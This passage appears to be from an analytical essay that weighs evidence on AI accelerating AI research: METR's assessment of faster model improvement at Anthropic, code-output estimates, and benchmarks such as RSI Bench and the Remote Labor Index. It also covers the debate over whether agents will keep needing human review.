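The most important evidence for large gains comes from an AI company's own research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free tokens and access to their models.

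METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If the pace has doubled, AI help alone would have raised it by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 1.8.

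This result is useful because it measures the outcome of the research. Any time that Anthropic's staff lost to failed runs, reviews and hidden bugs would have slowed the improvement of its models, yet the pace still rose. The result doesn't show how many tokens the help used, or what a company with less skilled staff and a smaller budget could expect.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 with models from other companies included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

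In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In another estimate, based on this increase, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. SlopCodeBench gives reason to doubt this, because the agents' programs there were more than twice as verbose as human ones.

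### A lasting limit or a shrinking cost

People draw two conclusions from this evidence. Some think failures will confine agents to work that people supervise or machines can check. Orosz expects engineers with a good sense of software design to become more important, and Horthy came to doubt that unattended agents can write good code. If they are right, rules like Amazon's will remain or spread, and the largest gains will come in work with good automatic tests. Better models would raise p, but companies would still pay for most of the review.

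In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Someone would still have to find what was missing and supply it, which could take almost as long as doing the whole task. In November, Hong tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

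Others think the failures are temporary and do less harm with each generation of models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors with little human help. It emphasises that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. On this view, agents should soon need much less supervision, even on open-ended research.

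*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, December 2026) tests agents on that kind of work by having them try to improve on working baselines in 45 AI research tasks. An agent's score is the share of the gap it closes between the baseline and the best possible result. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. But the best possible result can be perfect accuracy, which people might not reach either, so a low score doesn't mean that the agents did worse than human researchers. Agents can also greatly speed up research before they can do all of it.

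The Remote Labor Index will soon give a clearer test of whether the cost of failures is shrinking. The best score rose from 15.8% to 41.3% between July and November, doubling about every three months, and can double only once more before it nears the maximum. If the cost is shrinking, the score should pass 80% during 2027, and clients should spend less time checking each project. If the need for human review is a lasting limit, progress should slow on projects such as architecture and animation, where a program can't easily tell whether the client would accept the work.
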